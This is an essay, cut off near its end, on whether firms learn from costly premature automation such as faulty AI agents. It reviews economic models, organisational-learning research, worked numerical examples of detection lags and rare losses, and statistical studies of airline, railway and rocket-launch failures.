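# Do firms learn from costly automation failures, and how fast?

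## The claim that markets will correct premature automation

Companies sometimes automate work too early, moving it from people to machines or software that cannot yet do the job. They then have to pay for the errors, hire people back or abandon the project. The same risk now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as paying a refund or changing a booking, rather than only producing text. A deployment is premature if its expected total costs, including those of failures, exceed its benefits when the firm launches it.

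Some firms are automating quickly. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the software company Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents, and the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. If some of these decisions turn out to be premature, correcting them will depend largely on whether the firms find out, and how soon.

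One answer is that firms will discover they automated too early because they bear the losses. A firm that automates too early loses money on wrong payments, departing customers, legal bills and repair work. These losses show up in its accounts, and its managers, who answer to owners, look for the cause and then repair the software or bring people back. Rivals see this and hold off, or copy the repaired version. In its strongest form, the claim requires managers only to respond to losses, not to foresee them. It also doesn't require every firm to respond, since a firm that keeps losing money shrinks or closes. The alternative is a regulator who decides in advance, and who will usually know less than the firm about whether a particular agent works in its back office.

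### Who makes the argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most developed version of this claim for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations change slowly even when technology changes quickly. They also expect people to stay in control of AI systems, and give a commercial reason: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

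That sentence rests on the view that a system must perform reliably on minor tasks before firms trust it with major ones, so most bad systems fail early and do little damage. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone sending a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They add that agents in customer service or travel booking make mistakes too costly for firms to simply let the agents learn on the job, which slows the spread of agents that are not ready.

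Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious and open about its safety record, leads the field. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They think safety caused much of the difference in how the companies fared. But they also say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind, so the example is not purely about markets.

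Kapoor and Narayanan would probably not object to this point, since they never propose leaving the matter to markets alone. They write that market forces will give firms an adequate incentive "in many cases" and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. They describe races to the bottom on safety in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. In each industry, companies could push the cost of poor safety on to others, and the race ended once regulation made them bear it. They also acknowledge that a company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they oppose restrictions on which AI models companies may release. But they want governments to spend much more on resilience, the capacity to withstand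 harm and recover from it. Narayanan's summary, published by O'Reilly, is that safety is amenable to "well-understood market and regulatory interventions".

Others see less need for regulation. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, argued in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that precautionary rules prevent learning by trial and error, and that nobody sees the loss because it consists of innovations that never happen. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock call this position "Let the Market Handle It"; government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave reporters in Paris a looser version, according to Fortune (2023), saying "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." LeCun often compares AI with the turbojet, which engineers made safe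 by working on it. When he did so in Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, the editors added a note that the trial and error behind aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. The aviation industry did learn from its failures, but the people harmed were mostly outside it.

### The case that firms adopt too fast

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach nearly the opposite conclusion without assuming that anyone is careless. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, and each year without one makes it less likely. If it does come, some sectors will be unable to switch back. A planner who cares about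 everyone's losses should then move a sector to the new technology only when

gain today > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector cannot switch back).

Here μ is the current belief that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck. Because μ falls with time, the best path is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. The last bracket is smaller for a firm that bears only part of the damage, so the firm switches sooner than the planner would. Acemoglu and Lensman call the resulting adoption "inefficiently fast". They propose taxes that differ by sector or, failing that, keeping the technology out of the most hazardous sectors until the risk has fallen.

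They call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to treat its conclusions with caution. They are concerned with social damage (disinformation, mass unemployment, cyber attacks), which is quite different from an agent making mistakes on invoices. But their points about who bears the damage and whether a firm can undo its decision also apply to the claim that markets will correct premature automation.

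Joshua Gans, also an economist, disputes a third assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge about harm arrives over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the case where harm is discovered only through use, so waiting teaches nothing. If adoption is reversible, the best policy is then often to adopt widely, watch for harm, and stop if it appears. If adoption is irreversible, the reason for caution returns, although some early use may still be worthwhile. Gans's result is the best formal support for the trial-and-error argument, but it depends heavily on adoption being reversible.

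### Five conditions

A firm's own losses will lead to a lasting correction of a premature deployment only if five conditions hold. Researchers can look for evidence on each condition separately.

For markets to correct premature automation, the firm has to pay for the failure. If the loss falls on customers, job applicants or the public, the firm's accounts may look fine. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an unusual example in which the AI works perfectly. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, s, but the laid-off worker also stops spending an amount, ℓ, and that loss spreads across all N firms in the market, so each bears only ℓ/N. If automation gets harder at a rate k as it proceeds, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, although all of them would earn more at (s − ℓ)/k. With the paper's illustrative numbers, firms in a highly competitive market automate twice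 as much as would be best for them jointly. Watching rivals does not help, because every firm in the model already foresees everything. The paper is about layoffs and demand rather than faulty agents, but it shows that good information does not stop firms from automating too much when most of the loss falls on others.

Next, somebody at the firm has to notice the failure, so it must show up in a number or a complaint that a person looks at. Tests before launch may not reveal it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation but did far worse in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during validation the tool was relying on doctors having already recognized the condition it was supposed to predict.

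A firm can notice a loss without knowing what caused it. When a self-driving car crashes, people immediately suspect the car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, where researchers still dispute which harms, if any, the algorithms cause. Many office uses of agents probably fall between these two cases, because when sales dip or complaints rise, there are several plausible causes.

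A firm that has found the cause of a failure may still be unable to afford to reverse the automation. It may have dismissed the people who did the work or signed a long contract with the supplier. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to remove language models from secondary education even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. If reversing the automation would cost a firm more than the continuing loss, keeping it is sensible and is not evidence that the firm failed to understand the problem.

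Finally the firm has to remember. Staff leave, and the next project has a different name and a different supplier.

If each of the five conditions held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in about one case in three. The four-in-five figure is only illustrative, and in practice the conditions are surely related, but the calculation suggests why a claim may often fail even when each step sounds likely.

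### The correction lag

Even where all five conditions hold, correction takes time. The correction lag runs from the start of a harmful deployment to its correction and has four parts. Detection lasts until someone notices the loss, attribution until the firm accepts that the deployment caused it, decision until someone with authority chooses a remedy, and execution until the remedy is in place.

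In a hypothetical case, an online shoe retailer lets an AI agent decide refund claims. The agent pays customers who say that a parcel never arrived, without checking the courier's delivery record, and other customers find out.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Part of the lag that ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent starts deciding refunds | – | – |
| 15 June | The finance team sees that refunds have risen from 6% to 9% of sales | Detection | 15 weeks |
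| 24 August | After weeks of blaming a new courier, managers audit 400 refunds and accept that the agent is at fault | Attribution | 10 weeks |
| 21 September | The board decides to give refund decisions back to staff | Decision | 4 weeks |
| 30 November | The retailer has hired and trained enough people, and the agent stops | Execution | 10 weeks |

The whole lag is 39 weeks, and the retailer loses money throughout. It could have switched the agent off in an afternoon in August, but it had nobody to take over the work. If a newspaper reported only the launch in March and the board's decision in September, a reader would put the lag at 29 weeks, missing the last ten, and would not know that the managers spent ten weeks blaming the courier. Most evidence about real firms has gaps like these.

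### Fixing, reversing and learning

The retailer could instead have kept the agent and added a rule that it must check the delivery record before paying. This local fix might well be the cheapest remedy, but it would not prevent the next fault, such as approving refunds too readily when customers send photographs of damaged shoes. Returning the work to staff is a reversal, which stops every fault in the agent's refund decisions at once, including those nobody has found, but also gives up whatever the agent did well.

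Neither remedy shows that the firm has learned anything general. Lasting learning is a change in practice that carries over to new projects and survives a change of staff, so evidence of it would come later and from another part of the business. If the retailer automates supplier invoices in 2027, for example, it would show lasting learning by auditing a sample of payments from the first week, and by still doing so after the managers who remember the refunds have left.

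Rivals may learn too. Another shoe seller might read about the episode and test its own agent against false claims before launch. Researchers call this vicarious learning. Without it, the market could correct premature automation only by each firm making the same mistake at its own expense. But rivals can learn this way only if the failure becomes public, and the retailer has strong reasons to prevent that.

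An industry can also improve through selection, without any firm learning. Suppose the retailer never works out what went wrong, runs short of cash and sells itself to a competitor with better controls. The industry's refund decisions then get better on average. Uber's sale of its self-driving unit and the closure of Cruise look at least partly like selection, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on it when they point to the link between safety and market success. The result may be just as good for the public as if firms had learned. But selection can be slow, because a rich company can survive a bad deployment for years, and it does little about losses too small to threaten a firm.

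### Why a reversal does not prove a mistake

A firm that reverses an automation decision may still have been right to try it, as Gans's model shows. Suppose an agent brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40% chance of being faulty, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. The expected result in the first period is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. But the firm learns whether the agent is faulty by using it. If it is faulty, the firm stops. If it is sound, the firm gains another 1 in the second period. With second-period gains valued at 90%, that 60% chance of gaining 1 is worth 0.54 today, so deployment has an expected value of −0.2 + 0.54 = +0.34.

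In general, with benefit b, damage d, probability of fault μ and discount factor δ, deployment is worthwhile when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff formula in the same proof gives a plus.) With these numbers the limit is about 49%, compared with 33% without the value of learning. A firm that followed the rule at a 40% risk would reverse four deployments in ten, but would have been right to try all ten. Such a trial is premature only if the information it yields is not counted as a benefit, and it seems reasonable to count it. Gans's decision-maker is a planner who weighs everyone's losses, so the reasoning applies to a firm only where the firm itself bears the damage. It also supports a small trial better than it supports dismissing a whole department, which is hard to reverse.

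A firm that drops its agent did not necessarily automate too early. The supplier may have raised its prices since the launch, or managers may have blamed the agent for a problem the courier caused, in which case dropping it was the mistake. A firm that keeps its agent may be satisfied with it, or may not have checked how well it works.

### What older technologies can tell us

Agents have a short record, so much of the evidence on correction must come from older technologies and from other business decisions that are hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this kind of comparison by arguing that the pace of change depends on organisations. Factories had electric power for decades before it brought large productivity gains, which came once owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. The correction lag is likewise largely the time people spend on tasks such as reading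 accounts, arguing about causes and hiring.

The comparison with older automation is weaker where the technology matters. The supplier of an AI agent may replace its underlying model without the customer asking, whereas a welding robot does not change overnight. Many firms may also run the same model and encounter the same fault in the same week, which seldom happened with machinery. Older cases are therefore a better guide to how long managers take to accept the cause of a failure and act on it than to how long a fault stays hidden or how quickly a firm can switch the system off.

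## How organisations learn from results, and when results mislead them

The claim that firms' own losses will correct premature automation assumes that firms learn by trial and error. Levitt and March (1988) describe much the same process in *Organizational Learning*. In their account, an organisation acts mostly through routines, which include its rules, technologies and shared beliefs. It compares the results of a routine with a target, then uses the routine more if it met the target and less if it didn't. They add that managers distinguish success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either.

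This kind of learning can work very well. Researchers who studied aircraft factories from the 1930s onwards found that labour costs fell predictably with experience. If the labour cost of the first airframe is C₁, the labour cost of the nth is about C₁ × n^(−a), where a is a constant. With a = 0.32, every doubling of total output cuts this cost by about 20%. But factory workers repeat nearly the same task many times, and managers soon know what each airframe cost. Firms that automate office work often have fewer results to learn from, and those results may arrive late or have several possible causes.

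### Crediting the wrong cause

Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood how their actions affected the result. It happens most easily when results hardly depend on what the firm does. In very good times almost any routine meets the target, so managers credit whatever they were doing and may leave its faults uncorrected. An online retailer that launches an AI agent just as its main competitor closes will probably have a good year even if the agent is bad. In very bad times no routine meets the target, and managers drop one after another, including some that were sound.

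Moving targets can also hide a failure. Organisations often base their targets on past performance. Suppose customer satisfaction falls by one point a month after a firm installs an agent, and the target is the average of the previous three months. From the third month on, satisfaction is two points below target. After a year it has fallen by twelve points, but the monthly report still shows a shortfall of two.

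Even a firm that sees the problem may keep an inferior procedure because its employees are skilled at it. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. A better procedure performs worse when employees try it because they have had little practice with it. Before automation, the trap may lead a firm to reject a good agent. A few years later, it may lead the firm to keep a faulty one, because employees have become expert at working around its faults and few remember how to do the job without it.

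Some results never enter a firm's memory. Levitt and March mention companies that forecast the return on an investment and never compare the forecast with the outcome. They were also concerned about automation. Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s, made stored procedures easier to find but lacked the casual checks that people make when they look something up. For example, a clerk who opens a file to find an address may notice that the invoice in it looks wrong.

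### Results nearby and results elsewhere

Organisations try to make experience easier to interpret by dividing it among departments. Each has its own budget and tries its own improvements, largely ignoring their effects on the others. Levinthal and March (1993) argue in *The Myopia of Learning* that this helps people learn but also makes them overlook the long run, other parts of the system, and failures. A support department that installs an automated agent may report lower wage costs while the returns department deals with more angry customers.

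Connecting the departments more closely is only a partial remedy. Levinthal and March observe that tightly connected organisations are good at detecting errors but poor at diagnosing them, because a problem in one place soon shows up everywhere. Loosely connected organisations have the opposite difficulty. A firm that reorganises to detect errors sooner may therefore take longer to identify their causes.

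Employees can also hide a fault by coping with it. If support staff quietly correct the agent's mistakes, their managers have less reason to question the decision to use it. Dissatisfied customers may have a similar effect if they leave instead of complaining. The firm then loses a chance to improve, and its remaining customers are less demanding. In both cases, the people who know about the problem deal with it themselves, so the firm corrects too little.

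Levinthal and March also describe a failure trap, in which firms change too often. Most new ideas are bad, even good ones tend to perform poorly until people have practised them, and expectations fall more slowly than they rise. A firm can therefore keep replacing disappointing systems without using any of them long enough to find out whether it would have worked. An outsider might think the firm was correcting its mistakes quickly.

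### Quitting after the first loss

A firm can overcorrect even when it records every result accurately. Suppose that each use of an AI agent gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. The average value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4 per use, so the agent is worth keeping. But a firm that quits at its first loss has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of quitting within ten uses. On average, it makes a total of 40 by the time it stops, while 100 uses would have made about 400. In 41% of cases the loss comes within the first five uses and leaves the firm with a net loss, so the agent looks like a bad idea in the accounts.

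A firm that thinks too well of an agent keeps using it and eventually finds out, but a firm that thinks too badly of it stops using it and gets no further evidence. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They show that the resulting bias works against risky and new options, and AI agents are currently both. Competitive selection produces the same bias, because it also reproduces whatever has recently succeeded.

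This can happen even if the firm does not abandon the option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The true average is zero. If the first two results average +1, the ten later results dilute them, and the expected overall average is 2/12, or about +0.17. If the first two average −1, only one later result dilutes them, and the expected overall average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but bad ones have a larger effect on the final average. When individual results have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

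Learners who correctly allow for sample size do better. Denrell proves that they are right on average, although in the standard case of normally distributed results, most still end up too pessimistic and a minority are optimistic enough to balance them. The bias shrinks with experience, and the simple average is unbiased if the number of trials is fixed. A firm could therefore decide before launch to judge the agent after 200 uses, unless something intolerable happens first. However, Denrell and March point out that firms that react more slowly also stay longer with options that really are bad.

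### Losses too rare for a pilot

An agent can also look good for a long time while costing more than it saves. Suppose it saves 1 on every invoice it processes but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each time of paying a fraudulent one and losing 20,000. The expected loss from fraud is 2 per invoice, so the firm loses 1 per invoice on average by using the agent. But 90% of firms will see no fraud loss in their first 1,000 invoices, and 14% will see none in 20,000. The median first loss comes after about 6,900 invoices, which takes about ten weeks at 100 invoices a day and nearly two years at ten a day.

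Both of these hypothetical agents have unusual losses, but they lead to opposite mistakes. With the invoice agent, managers mostly see savings and correct too late. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes this as the usual pattern when people learn from experience, because they tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. The hot stove effect is an exception that can appear once the rare event has happened. The same firm may therefore worry too little about an agent for two years and then, after a loss, be too afraid of it for the next five.

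Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear safety, where serious accidents are so rare that engineers experience almost nothing but success and are likely to become overconfident. Promotion adds to the problem because companies promote managers who have done well, some of them only through luck. The people deciding whether to expand an automation project have therefore, on average, seen fewer failures than they should expect in future.

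A trouble-free pilot only puts an upper limit on an agent's likely failure rate. Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on that rate after n tasks without a failure is about 3/n. If an agent fails with probability p on each task, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trouble-free tasks | Approximate upper bound on the failure rate |
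|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The invoice agent breaks even at one failure in 20,000 tasks. A pilot of 1,000 tasks with no failures cannot rule out a failure rate sixty times as high. To rule out a loss-making agent at this level of confidence, the firm would need about 60,000 tasks without a failure. At the agent's actual failure rate, the chance of that is only about 1 in 400, so the longer pilot would almost certainly expose the problem. If the firm stopped at the first loss, the pilot would cost it about 10,000 on average, which is a lot for a pilot but much less than the cost of using the agent for years.

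The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent and that later ones resemble those in the pilot. But firms often try an agent on easier cases first, and a supplier may replace the underlying model partway through, which makes the earlier results less informative. The rule covers only failures that somebody notices, so if nobody checks the invoices, 60,000 payments without a complaint are weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

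### When the costs come later

Formal models of learning often assume that results follow immediately from actions. Hazhir Rahmandad's *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (2008) drops this assumption, because many decisions affect a firm's results only after changing its skills, staff or reputation. In his earlier thesis, *Three essays on modeling dynamic organizational processes* (2005), Rahmandad simulated organisations that had to divide resources between activities. He tested four methods of learning, some much more rational than others, and misjudging the delay between action and result significantly impeded learning with all four.

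For example, suppose a firm replaces its support staff with an AI agent and immediately saves 100 a month. Service gets worse and customers gradually leave, so the lost profit is zero in the first month and grows by 20 every month after that. A review after one quarter would show a clear success. But the firm only breaks even in month six and loses money from month seven, and by the end of month eleven its total gain since launch is gone.

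If the managers bring the staff back in month eight, they give up the saving of 100 immediately, but customers take longer to return. That month's result is −140, compared with −40 if they had kept the agent. They might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the reversal was the mistake.

Management experience does not necessarily help. Rahmandad and Gary (2023), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, ran two experiments in which people managed a simulated service firm. Participants with management experience were more confident in their existing beliefs than the others, and performed worse when the firm did not work as they expected. Rahmandad and Gary add that delays and uncertainty may lead decision-makers with similar beliefs to settle on similar strategies. If so, the fact that rival firms use the same strategy would be weak evidence that it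 is the right one.

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman explain a related problem in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001). A factory's output depends on how long people work and on the condition of its machines and skills. If managers cut maintenance and training, output rises at once because people have more time for production, but the machines and skills deteriorate later. Managers may then blame the workers and press them harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance. If managers increase maintenance instead, output falls first and improves later, and people may not credit the maintenance for preventing breakdowns.

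Checking an AI agent's work has the same disadvantage. An employee who audits 400 refunds a month costs money every month, but if the audits prevent large losses, the firm sees little evidence of their value. A manager looking for savings may then cut the audits, which saves money until the next serious failure.

A serious failure may restore the audits, but perhaps not for long. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, begin with NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, seventeen years apart. In their simulation, attention to safety jumps after a serious error and then fades, and the organisation's knowledge grows or decays with it. Firms that take safety seriously have fewer errors, so they learn less from failure. Liu and Triantis built the model from existing theories and studies without adding new data,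 so it shows that such a cycle is possible but does not show how long firms remember. Statistical studies of accidents are better suited to measuring that.

### Spending more on a failing project

A firm may also receive clear bad news and continue anyway. Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for cases where people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In the classic experiment, Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), business students played executives deciding how much more money to give a company division that had already been funded once. When the division had done badly since then, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more than students who had inherited somebody else's choice. Staw attributed this to people's desire to justify their earlier decisions.

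Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the entry for Staw's experiment in an online atlas of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure. The 365 participants in the failed replication simply invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a test registered in advance. The effect may well be real in some settings, but these results are a weak basis for assuming that managers generally escalate because they feel responsible.

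Firms could also persist because, as Levitt and March argue, people who support a policy tend to interpret its failure as a sign that the organisation has not pursued it vigorously enough. This explanation is easy to believe about an AI agent, because there is usually a newer model or another set of instructions to try, and sometimes the next version does work. New leaders tend to judge their predecessors' results more harshly. A change of chief executive might therefore shorten the attribution and decision parts of the correction lag, but the new chief executive could also cancel a sound project.

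The usual advice is to have someone other than the original decision-maker decide whether to continue. This may help less than expected if feeling responsible is not what makes managers persist. Another common remedy, making people accountable for their decisions, also has weak support. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* entry lists a replication that did not reproduce the original effects. Histories of failed software projects may be more informative than these experiments because the managers had their own budgets and careers at stake.

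### What firms learn from each other

A firm whose own experience is too small or too slow can learn from other firms. A thousand firms running 1,000 tasks each would together experience about 100 of the rare invoice losses. But each firm mostly sees a biased selection of the others' results. Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) starts from the fact that managers can observe only the organisations that have survived, and that books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. A risky practice that makes no difference to average performance can then appear to improve it, because managers don't see the firms it ruined.

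If 100 firms each use the invoice agent for 1,000 tasks, their expected savings total 100,000 and their expected losses total 200,000. But about 90 of them will have no losses and can truthfully say that the agent saved them 1,000 each. If the other ten or so close, or drop the agent without saying why, a manager who asks other firms about the agent will hear only good reports.

Krakovsky (2004) recounts that Denrell noticed the problem at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker described these entrepreneurs as persistent and able to win support for ideas that most people doubted. Denrell thought that someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. He also thinks that better data would solve only part of the problem, because people call a risky decision visionary or reckless depending on whether it worked.

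Firms can mislead each other even without hiding anything, if they see others' choices before the results. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of this herding in 1992. In a simple version, an agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and each firm runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The first firm follows its test. The second follows its own test if it agrees with the first firm's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt the agent, the third should adopt it even if its own test was negative, because two adoptions are stronger evidence than one test. The third firm's choice therefore reveals nothing about its test, so the fourth firm is in the same position, as is every firm after it.

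With these numbers, the herd settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time. A firm that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so hundreds of firms learn hardly anything from each other. If 100 firms shared their test results, they would almost always find the right answer. Other companies could copy Block's job cuts before anyone could know the results.

Herds can also reverse quickly, because later firms know that everyone is relying on very little evidence. One well-publicised failure may stop adoption throughout an industry, including at firms where the agent works. An industry can therefore adopt too early and then overcorrect.

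Real firms do not always copy so readily. Levitt and March cite studies in which the spread of new technology depended more on how well it suited each organisation than on imitation. In other cases, including civil-service reform in American cities, suitability better explained early adoption, while imitation seemed to explain later adoption. They also warn that shared experience is often less varied than it looks. For example, ten firms with the same supplier and consultant may all be drawing on the same experience. Levitt and March add that part of what an organisation hears from others may be its own account repeated back to it.

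Copying can also correct mistakes. Park and Puranam, in *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials*, used computer models to show that learning from others can help even when the others know no more than the learner, because it compensates for the limits of individual trial and error. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* makes a similar case about following the majority. This is probably because someone who gave up on an option after bad luck sees others still using it and tries again, which works only if enough people are still trying it. Levinthal and March point out that a firm that experiments bears the costs while the benefits spread to everyone, so each firm has a reason to let others go first.

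### Learning without waiting for losses

A defender of the market argument can reply that firms can learn from more than disasters. They can test an agent before launch, record its near misses and compare it with the old way of working. Each method helps with a different problem.

Before launch, a firm can test an agent on situations that are rare in practice. It can write 500 fraudulent invoices and see how many the agent pays, rather than wait for one skilled fraud to turn up among 10,000 real invoices. Levitt and March describe organisations that supplement their experience with hypothetical histories, or accounts of events that might have happened, and warn that these introduce errors of their own. A test covers only the kinds of fraud that somebody thought to include, so it works best where people already know how the task goes wrong, as they usually do in accounts departments.

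Near misses help a firm learn when they are much more common than real failures. Suppose that for every fraudulent invoice the agent pays, it tries to pay 50 more that a spending limit blocks. The agent then has a near miss about once every 200 tasks. A pilot of 1,000 tasks should produce about five, and the chance of seeing none is below 1%. But the firm has to record the blocked payments and treat them as warnings, and it could easily mistake them for proof that the spending limit works. The near misses must also have the same cause as the real losses.

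A controlled trial can show whether the agent caused a change in results. The firm sends cases at random to the agent or to its staff over the same period, so a new courier or a change in the economy affects both groups alike. If the agent raises the share of orders refunded from 6% to 9%, the firm would need about 1,200 orders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A busy retailer could collect those in a few days, but it would have to run the trial for longer if the loss grows as dishonest customers discover the agent's weakness.

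Measuring the rate of rare disasters takes far larger trials. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 with the same confidence, a firm would need about 470,000 tasks in each group. Controlled trials are therefore good at revealing frequent, moderate losses, but for rare and very large ones a firm needs deliberate tests, near-miss records or a limit on how much the agent can spend.

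A trial also keeps some of the staff doing the work, so the firm saves less than it hoped. But those staff can take over if the agent fails, which might shorten the execution part of the firm's correction lag from months to days. A firm that dismisses the whole department on launch day has no staff to compare the agent with and no one to take over from it.

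## Statistical studies of accidents, launches and recalls

Management researchers have tried to measure how much organisations learn from failure, mostly in aviation, railways, spaceflight and manufacturing, where failures are public and recorded. They typically follow a group of organisations for many years and test whether those with more past failures go on to fail less often, after adjusting for size, age and general technical progress.

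### Varied accidents at American airlines

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 310 American commercial airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. An accident kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft, while an incident is a lesser event that affects or could affect safety. They define learning as a fall in the rate of accidents and incidents, which averaged about 4 per 100,000 departures.

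Haunschild and Sullivan mainly asked whether airlines learn more from events with varied causes or from events with similar ones. They sorted the causes in official accident reports into 23 categories and calculated a diversity score, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with one cause scores 0, and an accident with four causes in different categories scores 1.39. In a 1995 accident at Delta, turbulence seriously injured a flight attendant who had not sat down when the pilot said to, and investigators named that as the only cause. They listed six causes for a 1997 accident at Southwest, including birds in an engine, a badly handled take-off, and a flight attendant who ordered an evacuation without telling the captain.

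Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer such events. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average rate. For variety across an airline's events, the same increase was associated with 1.66 fewer, about two fifths of the average rate. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of past events (about five, with older events counting for less) was associated with only about 0.2 fewer.

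An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of why variety might help. The airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline investigated both and realised that pilots and mechanics were rushing because the company stressed on-time departures so heavily. If two pilots had skipped the de-icing, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots.

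For airlines, having had more events with a particular cause did not reduce later events with that cause, except in accidents that had only one cause. This suggests that firms that use AI agents may not learn anything more general from repeatedly fixing the same kind of fault. A retailer is more likely to notice that nobody checks its agent's payments against other records if the agent pays both false refund claims and duplicate invoices than if it makes only one of these mistakes.

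The largest carriers were an exception, as their accident rates did not fall with the variety of their own accidents. Among airlines with mixed fleets, rates fell as the whole industry flew more miles. That could reflect better aircraft, tighter regulation or lessons from other airlines, and these cannot be separated in the data. Haunschild and Sullivan also reproduce older figures for eleven large airlines, all of which had lower accident rates in 1981–86 than in 1957–60. American Airlines went from 24.8 accidents per million departures to 3.8. Because all eleven improved, it is hard to tell how much each learned from its own mistakes.

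Luck also makes these results harder to interpret, because an airline that has had an unusually bad year will usually have a better one next, whether or not it has learned anything. Haunschild and Sullivan think luck is unlikely to explain the effect of repeated causes, because the effect should then have appeared in every kind of accident, not only those with a single cause. But variety across events is closely correlated with the number of events (0.82), so luck may account for some of the larger effect of that variety. The result for variety within events is probably more reliable.

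### Railways and rockets

A firm's targets may influence whose failures it learns from. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. The further a railway's accident rate was from its target, the less it benefited from its own experience and the more it benefited from that of other railways. If office managers behave similarly, a firm whose agent is meeting its targets will pay less attention to news that the same agent has failed elsewhere. *Learning to learn from failures* (Desai, 2016), which also used railway data, found that a company's ability to learn from failure depended on its operating experience.

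The best-known result comes from Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), which covers 4,663 orbital launches by 36 organisations in nine countries, from Sputnik in 1957 to March 2004. Organisations improved after failures, especially large failures, but Madsen and Desai detected no effect of past successes. About 9% of the launches failed, though secondary sources differ on the exact number. Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives 443, while *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary in the business magazine strategy+business, gives 426.

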